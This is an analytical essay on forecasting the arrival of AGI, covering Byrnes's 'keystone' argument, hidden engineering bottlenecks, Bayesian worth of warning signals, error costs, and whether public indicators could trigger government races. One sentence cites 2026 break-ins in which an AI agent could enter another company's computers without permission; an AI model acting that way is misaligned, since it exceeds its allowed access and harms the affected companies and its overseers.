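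An objection associated with Paul Christiano is that someone would already have found such a valuable idea, because profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have built them years earlier. Byrnes replies that this does happen, as with wheels on suitcases, and that some problems are just hard. In 2025 he gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that had defeated everyone but might still have a simple proof. The proof of November 2026 is very long even in its rewritten form. A shorter one may exist, but the example no longer supports his argument much. Levent Alpöge found the proof with a language model, although Byrnes had expected such models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines.

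The genome argument sets only a loose limit on how complex the brain's learning algorithm can be. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each of which can carry two bits, so it can hold about 775 megabytes. If just 1% of that described how the brain learns, it would be equivalent to nearly 200,000 lines of code. An algorithm of that size could be one elegant idea with many details, or thousands of separate tricks that researchers would have to discover one by one.

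Other critics doubt that the missing part is in the cortex. The cortex may build a predictive model of the world, roughly as a language model does, while older parts of the brain supply motivation and guide learning. In that case, developers might be able to add the missing parts to a language model instead of starting again. Critics also doubt that a gaming card could run AGI. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a card. This is a good objection to the claim that almost anyone could build AGI, but it does not rule out a keystone, because large companies already have enough hardware.

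The brain is strong evidence that some undiscovered way of learning can produce general intelligence. The evidence that this method is compact, cheap and only a couple of years from superintelligence is much weaker and depends heavily on Byrnes's opinion of how the brain works. Still, a government would be unwise to rule out the keystone, because most of the signs it was watching would not reveal one.

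If AGI required a method that nobody had discovered yet, researchers would have no list of sub-problems that added up to it. Expert panels would say that extra money made little difference to the hardest problems. The production function for language models might still look excellent, which would keep spending high, but it would describe the wrong method. The largest laboratories might know no more than anyone else, because the discovery could come from a few people testing small models that did nothing impressive. Citation measures would not reflect the discovery until years later.

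The most useful warning would probably be a small system, trained from scratch, that learned an unfamiliar skill from far fewer examples than existing methods need. Governments could also track how much hardware is already available. One of Byrnes's critics estimated that a training run using as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000, and that this would fall to $30,000 within five years. If this is roughly right, a shortage of computing power would not delay anyone for long.

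### Problems that appear during construction

Byrnes expects rapid progress after the discovery partly because he cannot think of a bottleneck that would slow it. But engineers often discover bottlenecks only once they reach them. Levin and Maas accept that any ambitious programme will meet problems that were not apparent at the start, as the Manhattan Project did with its gun-type plutonium bomb.

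One reason is that early failures hide later ones. If an AI agent loses track of its task after ten minutes, developers can't find out what goes wrong after ten days until they fix that problem. The break-ins of 2026 are an example, since an agent can't reveal that it would break into another company's computers without permission until it has the skill to do so.

Tests can also leave out the conditions that matter. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens in flight, until the metal cracked after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The company's own test section had survived several times as many. But engineers had earlier subjected that section to unusually high pressure, which strengthened the metal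 around its weak points, so the test made the aircraft seem more durable than it was.

A short list of remaining problems may mean that nobody has tried to build the whole system. How the list changes during building is more informative than its length. Suppose a team starts with 20 problems. While building its first prototype, it solves five and finds eight new ones, so the list grows to 23. With the second prototype it solves six and finds three, and with the third it solves seven and finds one, which leaves 14. The fall from eight new problems to one is better evidence that the theory is ready for an engineering project than the original list was, because it shows that building the system has nearly stopped revealing new problems.

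Experience can also make people miss the threshold. Someone who has spent years fixing unexpected faults may expect them to continue forever, and Yudkowsky warned that frontier work will feel difficult until the end. The people who have built most of the system may therefore be among the last to notice the threshold. People who have never built it are more likely to announce the threshold too early.

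### What a signal is worth

Even a good signal can be wrong most of the times it appears if what it detects is rare. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that the field has reached the runway. It watches for signals that appear together 90% of the time when the field has reached the runway and 30% of the time when it has not. In 100 such situations, the field has reached the runway in ten, and the signals appear in nine of those. It has not reached the runway in the other 90, but the signals appear in 27 of them too. When the signals appear, the probability that the field has reached the runway is therefore 9/36, or 25%.

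People who agree about the signals can still reach different conclusions if they started with different probabilities. The same evidence would move one person from 5% to 14% and another from 30% to 56%. This is another reason to expect arguments about a runway to continue after the evidence is public.

A second, independent set of signals with the same accuracy would raise the probability from 25% to 50%. But if both sets depend partly on an investment boom, the second might follow the first 95% of the time when there is a runway and 80% of the time when there is not. Seeing the second set would then raise the probability only to 28%, and a third set with the same pattern would raise it to 32%.

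This problem is serious for the signs that outsiders can observe most easily, because a boom can increase capital spending, secrecy and confident statements from executives all at once. A weaker signal with a different cause would be more useful. If it appeared 60% of the time with a runway and 30% of the time without one, seeing it would raise the probability of a runway from 25% to 40%. A trial that gave extra money to randomly chosen sub-problems might supply such a signal, because investors' enthusiasm would not determine which problems got solved.

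The absence of signals is reassuring only about the kind of AGI that those signals can detect. Suppose that of 100 situations, ten have a runway, five are about to have a keystone breakthrough and 85 have neither. If signals appear 30% of the time both before a keystone and when neither is coming, their absence reduces the chance of a runway from 10% to less than 2% but slightly raises the chance of a keystone, from 5% to 5.5%.

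### The costs of each error

Whether 25% is enough to act on depends on what somebody would do and what they would lose if they were wrong.

| | Acts too early | Acts too late |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Wastes a sprint's budget and may provoke a rival | Finds that a rival or a company has a long lead |
| Laboratory | Builds data centres it cannot pay for | Loses its market, or has a dangerous system without safeguards |
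| Safety body | Loses the credibility it needs for its next warning | Has too little time to test systems and develop controls |

Call the cost of acting needlessly *a*, and the cost of failing to act when there is a runway *b*. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of a runway is greater than

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

For a safety body considering preparation, *a* might be 1 and *b* 20, so it should prepare if the probability is above about 5%. A government considering a sprint might set both *a* and *b* at 10, because a needless sprint could itself start a race, and would then need a probability above 50%. At 25%, only the safety body should act. These figures are invented, but they show why a single threshold for "the runway has arrived" would serve these organisations badly.

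If a laboratory rushes to train a dangerous system, much of the harm will fall on people other than its shareholders. The laboratory therefore has reason to proceed when it is less sure that the theory is ready than a government would want it to be. Fear of losing its market gives it another reason to start early.

If the safety body announced a runway every time the signals in the example appeared, three out of four announcements would be false, and people would soon ignore it. Publishing the 25% probability instead would avoid this. The body can also choose work that will be useful either way, such as better methods for keeping agents within their instructions, which companies already needed in 2026. Yudkowsky advised people who planned to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down their best current plan, so that they would not keep putting the work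 off.

Grace suggests a way to reduce the harm from acting late. Fire alarms work partly because somebody decided long beforehand what people should do when they ring. A person who writes a cautious rule years before an emergency does not look frightened, and the people who follow it can say they are only following the rule. A government could decide now, before anyone has a reputation to protect, that certain results would trigger inspections or talks with rivals.

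### Would a public measure start the race?

Each of these plans needs some measure of how close the runway is, but a measure that one government treats as a warning could encourage another to sprint. Levin and Maas reply that private guessing would be worse, and that a shared measure could help democracies judge whether an authoritarian rival had secretly begun a sprint.

A simple example can test the reply. Suppose two governments judge privately whether there is a runway, and each starts a sprint if it thinks it sees one. Each has a 20% chance of seeing a runway that does not exist and a 50% chance of noticing a real one. A public indicator has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real runway. The table gives the chance that at least one government starts a sprint, assuming all the errors are independent.

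| | No runway | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Both rely on private judgement | 36% | 75% |
| Both rely on the public indicator | 10% | 90% |
| Each starts if either one points to a runway | 42% | 97.5% |

An indicator that governments trust prevents most premature sprints but makes a sprint more likely once the runway exists. If the chance that a runway exists is 10%, the indicator lowers the overall chance of a sprint from about 40% to 18%. Levin and Maas's reply is therefore strongest while the runway is probably still some way off, as they believed it was in 2020.

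A government that fears its rival may act on an indicator showing that the theory is ready for an engineering project, but ignore one showing that it isn't, because it suspects that the indicator has missed something. Publishing the readings therefore makes a race more likely whether or not the theory is ready. An indicator could calm such a government only if it had a public record of correct forecasts and both sides had helped design it. Even then, the two governments would need a plan for the day it showed that the theory was ready, since both would see the reading at once.

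Publishing a measure is also less likely to set off a commercial race now than it was in 2020, because companies are already spending more than Levin and Maas expected a sprint to cost. But a credible announcement might still persuade governments to pool the companies' computers, close their laboratories to foreigners or sabotage a rival's data centres.

The risk depends on how much the measure reveals. A government can publish an estimate of whether ten times the money would speed up the work without revealing how to do the work. A detailed map of the remaining problems would help laboratories more, and an exact account of a missing idea would give them the idea. Levin and Maas's argument for openness is much stronger for the estimate than for the map.
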